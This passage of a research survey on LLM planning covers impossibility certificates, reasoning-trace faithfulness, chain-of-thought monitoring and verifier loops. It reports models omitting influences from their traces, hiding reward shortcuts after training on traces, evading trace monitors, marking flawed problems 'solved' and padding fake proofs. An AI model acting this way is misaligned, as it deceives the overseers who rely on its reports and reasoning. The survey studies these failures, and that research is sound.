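Feedback did little to correct models that wrongly declared a problem impossible. If a model proposed a faulty matching, the researchers could show it a doctor and a hospital that would rather be matched with each other, but if it declared the problem impossible, they had no faulty pair to point out. Letting the models write code helped on small problems, where a program could try every possibility. With 50 participants on each side, the programs often ran out of time. Some that finished reported that solvable problems had no solution, because their search method had failed to find one.

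### A verdict is not a reason

The small model that Wang and colleagues trained did much better than GPT-5.2, but it doesn't prove its claims that a problem has no solution. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 labelled examples of each problem to give either a solution or a statement that none exists. A program can check the solutions, but the model gives no evidence for the statements, even though an impossible colouring sometimes has a simple explanation, such as four points that are all linked to one another.

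The model also often failed to back its positive verdicts with a valid solution. With eight attempts per problem, it correctly judged 95.8% of the colourable networks to be colourable, but produced a valid colouring for only 6.8%. In the wiring problem, the figures were 100% and 23.4%. It had evidently learned to recognize which problems have solutions without learning to solve most of them. On wiring problems drawn from a different distribution, it detected only 75.6% of impossible cases, down from 99.8%. Such a model could help decide how to allocate search time, but nobody can check an individual verdict of "impossible" without solving the problem another way.

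The best recent models do usually give a reason. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution, and the other had a changed number or assumption that made it physically impossible. The prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed, but it allowed "cannot solve" as an answer.

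GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. The older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Models rarely rejected solvable problems, except for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It rejected 14 of the solvable problems and 10 of the impossible ones, always on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models rejected impossible problems 279 times and named the actual flaw in 275 of those cases.

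A model that solved more problems was not necessarily better at rejecting impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 solvable problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible problems, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

Some models described a flaw in a problem and reported success anyway. In one problem, a beam rests on soil that can push it up but not hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The impossible version adds a gauge reading that puts the same end 2.84 mm below its starting position. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, solved the problem without the gauge reading and marked it "solved". Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject impossible problems 12 times, and stated the flaw in all 12 answers. Software that read only the status would miss the flaw, which an engineer would find by reading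 the full text.

These results are encouraging, but they don't concern planning. In the beam problem, a model finds the contradiction by calculating the answer once and comparing it with the gauge. To show that a planning task is unsolvable, it would have to rule out every sequence of actions. Yang and Wang also relied on AI raters to judge the stated reasons, so even those reasons were not certificates.

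None of these studies asked a model to write a certificate and then ran a verifier on it. The format would not be an obstacle in simple cases. For the gripper task, a model would only have to list 32 facts that are never true, and the verifier could check the list. A Lean proof could also serve as a certificate. Until someone tests this on many tasks, the evidence shows that recent models can recognize and explain some impossibilities, but not that they can prove a planning task has no plan.

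### "Why not this other plan?"

People who question a plan usually have a particular alternative in mind and rarely ask for a proof that covers every other plan. The evidence they need depends on how precisely they describe that alternative.

VAL can replay a complete sequence of actions that someone proposes. Either a step fails, or the plan works and its cost shows whether it is better. The question "Why not go through Brussels?" is about every plan that passes through the city. To answer it, a planner can add a fact, "the truck has visited Brussels", that becomes true only when the truck drives there, and make that fact part of the goal. Suppose that routes join Brussels to both Paris and London. The shortest plan is then "load, drive to Brussels, drive to London, unload". VAL can confirm that this plan costs 4, and a lower-bound certificate can confirm that no plan through Brussels costs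 less, so the detour is worse than the original plan, which costs 3.

Such certificates are meant for programs, and few people would find one helpful. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) looked for ways to explain to people why a task is unsolvable. They first ignore some of the task's facts, which can only make it easier, until it has a plan. They then find the subgoals that every plan for the easier task must achieve, restore just enough facts to make the task unsolvable again, and report the first subgoal that can no longer be reached.

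In the gripper task, ignoring whether a gripper is free would let the robot pick up the balls, and every plan would then require a gripper to hold ball 1 at some point. With the ignored facts restored, the robot can't reach that subgoal. The explanation is therefore that the robot can never hold ball 1, because neither gripper is free and only dropping a ball would free one. This is much easier to follow than a list of 32 false facts. Language models may find it hard to produce such explanations on their own, since in the July 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, larger models and longer reasoning were only a little better at working out what must be true at some point in every plan.

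For schedules and budgets, a good explanation is often a set of conflicting requirements in which dropping any one removes the conflict. Suppose lunch in the Berlin itinerary took 90 minutes instead of an hour. The family would enter the museum at 10:00, stay two hours, travel for 15 minutes, eat for 90 and travel for another 15, so they would reach the bunker at 14:00 when they had to be there by 13:45. The cathedral and dinner are not part of the conflict, so the family would know that they could shorten lunch or choose a later entry to the bunker, but that moving dinner would not help.

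*ORPilot* (2026), which describes a tool that uses language models to formulate optimization problems, recommends finding such conflicts and explaining them in ordinary language. The tool itself responds to a report of infeasibility by having the model revise its formulation and try again. That makes sense if the model wrote a constraint incorrectly. But if the customer's own requirements conflict, repeated revision wastes time and could make the problem solvable by quietly weakening a requirement, much as Fable 5.1 ignored the gauge.

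If someone asks "Why not send the package by rail?" and the task doesn't include trains, the planner has to add them and plan again, or explain why the task's author left them out.

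## Does a model's written reasoning justify its plan?

A reasoning model's written reasoning, or trace, could provide a justification that a list of actions lacks, such as why no shorter plan exists. Whether it does depends on whether each step follows from the rules and the earlier steps, and whether those steps led the model to its answer.

Suppose a truck has to get from Paris to London within 7 hours. The tunnel route takes 6 hours and the ferry route takes 8. A model writes that the ferry would arrive too late and chooses the tunnel. But suppose the request also mentioned that the manager likes the tunnel, and that the model would have chosen the ferry if the manager had liked the ferry. Then the manager's preference decided the answer, even though the model's written argument is valid.

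Wrong steps can also lead to the right answer. Another model adds up the stages of the ferry route, gets 12 hours instead of 8, and rules out the ferry because of that total. If someone changed the total in its written reasoning to 5 hours, the model would switch to the ferry.

A reader can check whether the steps in a model's written reasoning are valid by working through them, but finding out what produced the answer takes an experiment, such as editing the request or the reasoning and running the model again.

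### Traces from the wrong maze

The validity of reasoning in ordinary prose is hard to measure because a sentence can often be read in several ways. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore used the task of finding a path through a maze on a 30×30 grid, where a program could check every line of a trace.

The training traces came from the search algorithm A*, which ranks each cell by the moves needed to reach it plus an estimate of the moves left to the goal. The estimate here is the distance along the grid, ignoring walls. A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total, moves it to a closed list and puts that cell's free neighbours on the open list. When it takes the goal off the open list, it has found a shortest path.

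Each of these operations adds a line to the trace. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the cell (1, 4) is one move from the start and at least two from the goal, so A* writes `create 1 4 c1 c2` when it puts the cell on the open list and `close 1 4 c1 c2` when it moves the cell to the closed list.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes with their A* traces and correct paths. A checker replayed the traces the models wrote for new mazes. It rejected a trace if, for example, a line referred to a wall or closed a cell that was not on the open list. The trace also had to reach the goal and yield the same path the model gave as its answer.

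Other models were trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but with the traces shuffled, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The table shows how the models did on new mazes of the type they had trained on, and on cave-like mazes, a type none of them had seen.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths | Correct paths in caves |
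|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | none | 10.0% | | 0.1% |
| No loops | from the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| No loops | from another maze | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | from the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | from another maze | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

Reasoning traces greatly improved the model's accuracy, but they helped at least as much when they were unrelated to the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. When they shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the shuffled share grew.

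Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably improve the traces either. It raised the random-walls model trained on matching traces from 56.2% correct paths to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The paper concludes that correct answers and valid traces show a pronounced lack of correlation. That is too strong for the no-loops model on familiar mazes, where 97.7% of correct paths came with an error-free trace. But in a separate test, the share of correct paths that had valid traces fell from 87.9% for searches as long as those in training to 51.8% for the longest ones. The results with shuffled traces show only that a model can benefit from text with irrelevant content. A model trained on relevant traces may still use what they contain.

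A long trace was not a reliable sign of a hard maze. The model trained on mazes without loops wrote longer traces on such mazes when A* needed a longer search, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but on mazes with random walls the correlation was 0.02.

### Should anyone read traces as thoughts?

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to argue that researchers should stop describing traces as thinking or reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers does not ensure that the steps are valid. Developers have also made traces look more like human notes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and the company gave the released model, R1, extra training to reduce this. Traces that read like careful work can make users too confident in a wrong answer.

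Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether a model's answer follows by logical steps from the request and the intermediate tokens together, and they conclude from current evidence that it does not. They accept that these tokens improve models' answers, and they don't object to research on why. They also don't require the reasoning to resemble a person's.

DeepSeek drew attention to a trace in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had realized something. The word could have followed a change in the model's internal activity, though the word alone doesn't show that it did. Kambhampati and colleagues go too far when they argue that the model has no internal state the word could reflect, since the next step differs only in having one more token to read. A transformer also reads its own internal activity at earlier tokens, and in the rhyming experiments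 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, that activity represented possible rhymes before the line began.

The dispute has continued while the models have improved. Quanta Magazine recounts that researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under surprisingly simple conditions, and that such models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both sides agree that writing out reasoning improves a model's answers, so better answers don't settle whether that reasoning justifies the plan.

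The maze models were small and trained only on mazes, so their results may not apply to other models. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which had ordinary pretraining, but this model was also small and was trained to copy traces the researchers had chosen. Frontier models learn much of how they work through problems during reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, which may favour steps that help.

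Another reply is that a monitor can rely on a model's written reasoning when the model cannot solve the task without it. A transformer can do only limited sequential work per token, so on a sufficiently hard task the written steps must carry some of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and found perfect or nearly perfect results in their tests.

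The results from the shuffled mazes are hard to reconcile with this reply. Those models did far better with traces than without, even though the traces were about another maze. The network may have done useful computation internally while it wrote the irrelevant traces, or the traces may have made training easier.

### What traces leave out

Bürger and colleagues tested the argument about necessary steps in October 2026 with four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. They counted a trace as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without a trace. To measure a detail's influence, they compared the model's answers with and without it. Suppose a model makes the correct diagnosis 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time otherwise. Then at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of its correct answers depended on that detail.

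On a difficult medical task, a patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a reasoning trace, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence. Using such details may be medically appropriate, but someone relying on the trace would not know that these details had affected the diagnosis.

A trace can be necessary and still incomplete because a model may need written steps for only part of a problem. For example, a model might need several lines to convert laboratory values into familiar units but adjust for the patient's age without writing anything down. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to be more reliable about anything the model can work out only over many consecutive steps, though they have not yet tested this. If they are right, a model planning a delivery would probably write down where each package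 is after every action, but might not mention why it preferred one depot to another.

Most research on omissions uses planted hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that someone favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

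Young's own test, published in March 2026, covered 12 open models. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The type of hint can matter even more than the model. In a logic-puzzle study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

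Users often see less than researchers do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a keyword search found mentions of the hints in 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of answers. Answers are usually shorter than traces, so the gap doesn't prove that models hide anything. But someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the mentions.

### When training changes what a model writes

If a model's trace mentions something undesirable, developers may be tempted to penalize the model for it. In October 2026, Google published an estimate, based on an existing run, of what happens when training acts directly on a model's traces. Google looked for shortcuts, or ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly.

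Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the traces, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so training on the traces probably caused the drop in mentions.

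This was a small run and not part of any released model, so a larger one might give different figures. But the direction of the result is easy to explain, because a model loses less reward by leaving the shortcut out of its writing than by giving it up. Google reports that it avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their traces. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Argon's traces are readable by default. The model can often evade monitoring when it has a reason to, but this lowers its performance on hard tasks, as expected if it needs the written steps there.

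Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its traces. The model may therefore have recognized the domain of a renamed planning task even when its trace named none, though it had almost certainly recognized Sokoban when it named it.

Developers can also reward good reasoning traces. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a "planner" model to write only the reasoning, which a fixed "executor" model then used to produce the answer. Part of the reward depended on how much the trace raised the executor's success rate, multiplied by a quality score from another model. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged 54.9% accuracy on coding problems, compared with 52.3% when the reward counted only the executor's results.

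In this arrangement, the planner can influence the answer only through what it writes, so a trace that raises the success rate must contain something useful, though it could also contain invalid steps. Because part of the reward comes from a model's rating of the text, a planner could learn to write whatever that model rates highly.

### Reasoning that a program can check

If a model writes its argument in a notation that a program can check, developers don't have to rely on anyone's opinion of it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models this way in May. Their notation for logic is small enough to explain in a short prompt, so a model doesn't need experience with a large system such as Lean. For instance, to derive B from "A" and "if A then B", the model names the rule and the two statements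 it uses. The checker rejects the step if either statement is missing.

The basic test has 400 problems, and the shortest correct proofs the models found had a median length of 19 lines. In a harder test of 200 problems, the proofs were about ten times as long. These problems resemble finding a fault in a circuit. The model is given the rules for each component and a wrong output, and it has to prove that at least one component is faulty.

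Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored every proof with a strict checker, which rejected any error, and a lenient one. The lenient checker repaired or overlooked small slips, such as a missing bracket or "B and A" in place of "A and B", but still rejected steps that did not follow.

| Model | Short proofs, strict | Short proofs, lenient | Long proofs, strict | Long proofs, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 44% | 94% |
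| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 97% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 10% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

On the long proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two GPT-5 models in the table usually had a sound argument but wrote at least one line incorrectly. Opus 4.5 made the fewest small slips per line of any model (3.9%), but most of its long proofs failed even when the checker ignored such slips. Length is probably not the only cause of these declines, because the harder problems also average about 18 basic statements instead of three.

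Gemini 3.1 Pro made a small slip in 5.7% of its lines. If slips were independent, fewer than 1% of 100-line proofs would contain no slips, yet 44% of its long proofs passed the strict checker. So the slips must have clustered in certain proofs, perhaps because the model repeated the same misunderstanding of the notation.

Many weaker models wrote something that looked like a proof when they could not find one. Half of DeepSeek-V3's long proofs contained words such as "omit", "brevity" or "skeleton", and some left out the whole argument. Models also often wrote invalid steps that they correctly rejected when shown the same steps in isolation.

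The newest models in this test date from early 2026, so current ones may do better. Another advantage of the method over reading traces is that if a proof passes a sound checker, its conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not the model reached it the way the proof suggests.

### What a reader can infer from a trace

The same is true of a trace in ordinary language if a reader confirms every step, assuming the reader can spot a bad step in many pages of text. The trace also has to support the specific claim in question. For example, the published summary of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about its 22-step block-stacking plan gives no reason to believe that the plan is the shortest possible, although it is.

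Errors in a trace are a reason not to trust the argument, but they don't show that the plan is wrong. Many of the maze models' correct paths came after invalid traces. If VAL can check the plan, VAL's result overrides any impression the trace gives.

A model's written reasoning is better evidence of what influenced its plan than of what didn't. If the model writes that it chose the tunnel because the manager likes it, the dispatcher has good reason to reconsider the choice. But the manager's preference may have determined the choice even if the model writes only about travel times. The dispatcher can test this by deleting the manager's remark, or changing it to favour the ferry, and running the model several times to see whether the choice changes.

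## Should the model or a separate program check the plan?

Checking a plan directly avoids having to interpret the model's reasoning. Either the model that wrote the plan or a separate program, such as VAL, can check it. The choice matters most when the model has to try again after the checker rejects a plan, because the checker's mistakes then affect which plans people receive.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

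Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed that models should only suggest plans and that separate programs should decide which ones to accept. Their design works like this:

1. The model reads the task and proposes a plan.
2. A translator, which can itself be a language model, puts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
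3. A set of checkers, called critics, test the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, for instance in its preconditions, timing and budget. Soft critics rate its style or how well it fits the user's preferences, and they may be language models.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can release it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' complaints into a new prompt, the model proposes another plan, and the process repeats from step 2 until it reaches a limit.

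Suppose the model's first plan for the truck is "drive from Paris to London, load in London, unload in London". VAL reports that the second step fails because the package is not in London. The next prompt includes this error, and the model replies with "load in Paris, drive from Paris to London, unload in London". VAL accepts this plan, and the dispatcher sees it only after that.

People help to write the rules and clarify the request, but they take no part in the loop. Someone who kept prompting until the answer looked right could steer the model towards it without noticing, much as questioners' reactions unintentionally guided the horse Clever Hans to the right answers in arithmetic.

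If the hard critics are sound, the system never releases a plan that breaks the rules they check, however bad the model is. But the model may never propose a valid plan. In early tests with VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks and 70% of logistics tasks, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks, because the model rarely guessed a valid plan. If a task has no solution, the loop runs to its limit and releases nothing. That is better than releasing an impossible plan, but the user can't tell whether the task was impossible or just too hard for the system.

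### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model has probability p of writing a valid plan on each try, its tries are independent, and the checker makes no mistakes. The chance of at least one valid plan in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.4, five tries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

Suppose 40 of 100 plans are valid, and the checker accepts 95% of valid plans and 20% of invalid ones. It would accept 38 valid plans and 12 invalid ones, so only 76% of the plans it accepts would be valid.

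*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact chance of releasing a valid plan within k tries as (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ), where a is the chance that a try is both valid and accepted (here 0.38) and s is the chance that it is accepted (here 0.5). As k grows, the chance of releasing a valid plan approaches a/s, which is 76%, but never exceeds it.

| Tries allowed | Perfect checker: valid plan | Fallible checker: valid plan | Fallible checker: invalid plan | Fallible checker: no plan |
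|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| 5 | 92% | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| 10 | 99% | 76% | 24% | 0.1% |

Allowing the model more tries means it returns a plan more often, but some of the plans the checker accepts will be invalid. The invalid share is larger on harder tasks, where fewer of the model's proposed plans are valid. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed plans are valid, and the checker accepts 95% of valid plans and 20% of invalid ones. On average, it will accept 9.5 valid plans and 18 invalid ones, so about two thirds of the plans it accepts will be wrong.

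When a checker can miss errors, it can be better to stop early. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied programming tasks, where the checker is a set of tests that may miss bugs. Tasks that need many tries tend to be hard, so programs that pass late are more often wrong. When the researchers penalized each wrong program, the best number of tries was often below ten, and sometimes zero, even if running the model was free.

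The checker's error rates also depend on which model produced the work it is checking. On one set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch, so a firm that switches to a better model has to measure its checker's error rates again.

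### Why repeated tries fail together

The formula for independent tries overestimates how much retrying helps because tasks differ in difficulty. If a model always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate is 40% however many times it tries.

Real models fall between these extremes. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every try had an independent 27% chance of success, ten tries would solve 96% of the problems. The measured rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might expect, since different models tend to fail on the same problems.

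*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the same pattern in planning. GPT-4 solved 40% of Blocksworld tasks in one try, 68% within 15 tries and 72% within 25. If each try had independently had a 40% chance of success, GPT-4 would have solved over 99.9% of the tasks within 15 tries.

An error message might help a model more than asking it the same question again. Stechly and colleagues tested this with sound checkers on 100 Game of 24 tasks and 100 graph colouring tasks. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to give linked points different colours.

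| Share of tasks solved by GPT-4 | One try | 15 tries, same prompt | 15 tries, told only that the answer was wrong | 15 tries, told the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 28% | 36% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 40% | 38% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 68% | 60% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 9% | 10% | 8% |

They concluded that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Three of the four rows fit that conclusion. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error led to 19 more solved tasks than repeating the prompt did, too large a difference to attribute to chance.

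### What o1 gained from external checkers

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1-preview into the same kind of loop. They allowed up to ten rounds and stopped earlier if the results levelled off or the cost grew too high. The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of tasks solved.

| Task set | Solved alone | Solved with a checker | Rounds | Total cost, alone → with checker | Cost per solved task, alone → with checker |
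|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld (110) | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | $52 → $139 | $2.00 → $1.29 |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $43 → $203 | $6.13 → $8.47 |
| Hard graph colouring (50) | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27 → $56 | $0.83 → $1.19 |
| Travel planning (180) | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68 → $432 | $3.79 → $3.69 |
| Trips to ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | $131 → $535 | $16.41 → $17.27 |

Total costs rose steeply, but the cost per solved task changed much less, and in Blocksworld it fell. The checker also identified which answers were correct, so users of the loop would have received only those.

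The improvement in Blocksworld came partly from the feedback, not just from the extra tries. Seven independent tries, each with a 23.6% chance of success, would solve about 85% of the tasks, and differences in difficulty between tasks can only lower that figure. The loop solved 98.2%, so later tries must have been better than the first. In Sokoban, the same calculation gives 61%, but the loop solved only 43.6%, so o1-preview probably kept failing on the same puzzles.

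A cheap model run repeatedly with a checker can beat a more expensive model without one. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini with a checker and up to 50 rounds solved 97% for $2.48. But on the hard Blocksworld tasks, adding a checker raised o1-mini's success rate only from 0.9% to 10%, because a checker can't help much when the model rarely proposes a valid plan.

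The prices and models are from 2024. Newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro have a much higher success rate before any checking, and a loop with VAL would keep all of their valid plans and could add more.

### Can models check their own plans?

Having the model check its own plans gave poor results in the first experiments. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, letting it criticize and revise each plan until it approved one, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 55 of 100 tasks this way, compared with 40 on the first try and 88 when a separate program, VAL, checked the plans.

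GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans it ended with. That share overstates how often it missed errors, because the loop usually ended when GPT-4 approved a plan. When Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 Blocksworld plans, it accepted 19% of the invalid ones and rejected 15% of the valid ones. These error rates are close to those of the fallible checker in the example above.

On their other three tasks, self-critique lowered GPT-4's score from 16% to 2% in graph colouring, from 5% to 3% in the Game of 24 and from 4% to zero in Mystery Blocksworld. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected more than 95% of correct answers and often replaced them with wrong ones. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports a smaller drop on exam problems, from 35% to 33.9%.

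Vague instructions partly explain why models had done poorly at checking their own plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) used models from 2024 that were not reasoning models, but told them exactly how to check a plan. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, test whether they held, and write out the resulting state. With this prompt, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 56% to 80% on tasks with three to seven blocks. A prompt that only asked it to verify the plan by reasoning step by step raised the rate to 58%.

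The detailed prompt makes the model do VAL's checks itself. The best version of the method added worked examples of checking and took a majority vote of five checks. On PlanBench's tasks with three to five blocks, it raised Gemini's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% Gemini reached with a true validator. Most of the self-checker's remaining mistakes were approvals of invalid plans.

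Reasoning models need less guidance. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues asked models to judge whether plans from PlanBench were valid. GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, judged 99.6% of them correctly, and GPT-4o 80.4%. The general claim by Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) that language models cannot verify plans is therefore out of date for small tasks like these.

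Even a very accurate checker can mislead on hard tasks, because few of the plans are valid. GPT-5's reported scores imply that it accepted about 0.5% of the invalid plans. At that rate, if a model writes a valid plan 40% of the time, more than 99% of the accepted plans are valid. If it writes one only 1% of the time, about a third of the accepted plans are invalid, even if the checker is just as accurate on those harder tasks. VAL doesn't make such errors apart from rare bugs, and it costs almost nothing to run, so there is little reason to use GPT-5 instead when someone has already written the PDDL files.

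Adding more models as judges helps less than one might expect from the number of votes, because the models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the panel provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

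Voting can even strengthen a shared error. Iyengar found that at least six of eight models accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. Taking the majority verdict from nine checks on those problems, each by a randomly chosen judge, barely changed the share solved. On a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine checks raised the share solved by up to 4.8 percentage points.

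### Checking proofs written in prose

Mathematical proofs are a harder test of self-checking than small plans, because a proof in ordinary language leaves out steps and the checker has to decide whether each omission is obvious or a gap in the proof. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on competition proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 27 points because it led models to reject correct proofs.

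When models accepted a flawed proof, they had often repeated its faulty reasoning or filled in the missing argument without saying so. One of the most useful prompts made use of this by telling the model to repair the proof, then mark it wrong if the repair was more than trivial.

Training can also improve self-checking. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They trained this verifier to match experts' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier could get full reward for giving a bad proof the right score even if it made up the flaw, so they trained another model to check that the reported flaws were real.

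They then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own work. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment 24%. If a proof deserved 0, the model earned up to 0.24 for explaining what was wrong with it, and nothing for claiming it was correct. This reduces the incentive to bluff that comes from rewarding only right answers.

For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. The 64 checks came from one model, so they could all miss the same error, but the experts' grades show that self-checking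 was good enough to guide the search on these problems.

### Where the checker's rules come from

The main objection to LLM-Modulo is that most real tasks lack the formal rules that a critic like VAL needs. Even in *SokoBench* (2026), a test of reasoning models on the well-known Sokoban puzzle, the version with external tools relied on a domain that people had written and verified.

Kambhampati and colleagues reply that models can help to write the rules. A model drafts the actions with their preconditions and effects, an expert corrects the draft, and VAL can then use it for every later task in the same domain. Some critics don't need a complete formal model. For a travel-planning benchmark, they used a separate critic for each constraint, such as the budget. Language models wrote many of these critics and, with light supervision, listed which ones were needed. With these critics, GPT-3.5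 Turbo's success rate rose about sixfold, but from only 0.7%.

A set of partial critics guarantees only what those critics test. If none of them tests whether the family reaches the Berlin Story Bunker 15 minutes before its entry time, the loop can release a schedule that gets them there late. Running more rounds doesn't help, because every round lacks the same test.

Having a model write new formal rules for each plan introduces errors. Ramani and colleagues also had GPT-5 translate each plan and its rules into a formal model for an established checking program. About 7% of the results were unusable. On the rest, the program's verdicts were 95.9% accurate, worse than when GPT-5 judged the plans itself. Some formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

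Having an expert review the rules is more worthwhile when many plans share them. A delivery firm could spend a week correcting one description of its trucks and depots, then use it to check 200 plans a day. A family planning a single day in Berlin has no later plans to justify that work.

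## What changes when the model writes the problem and a solver finds the plan?

Once a task exists in PDDL, a classical planner can search for a plan as well as check one. The model then only has to translate the request into PDDL, which is called formalization. The planner's plan is valid for the task as written, but that task may not match the request if the model translated it incorrectly.

### One request from start to finish

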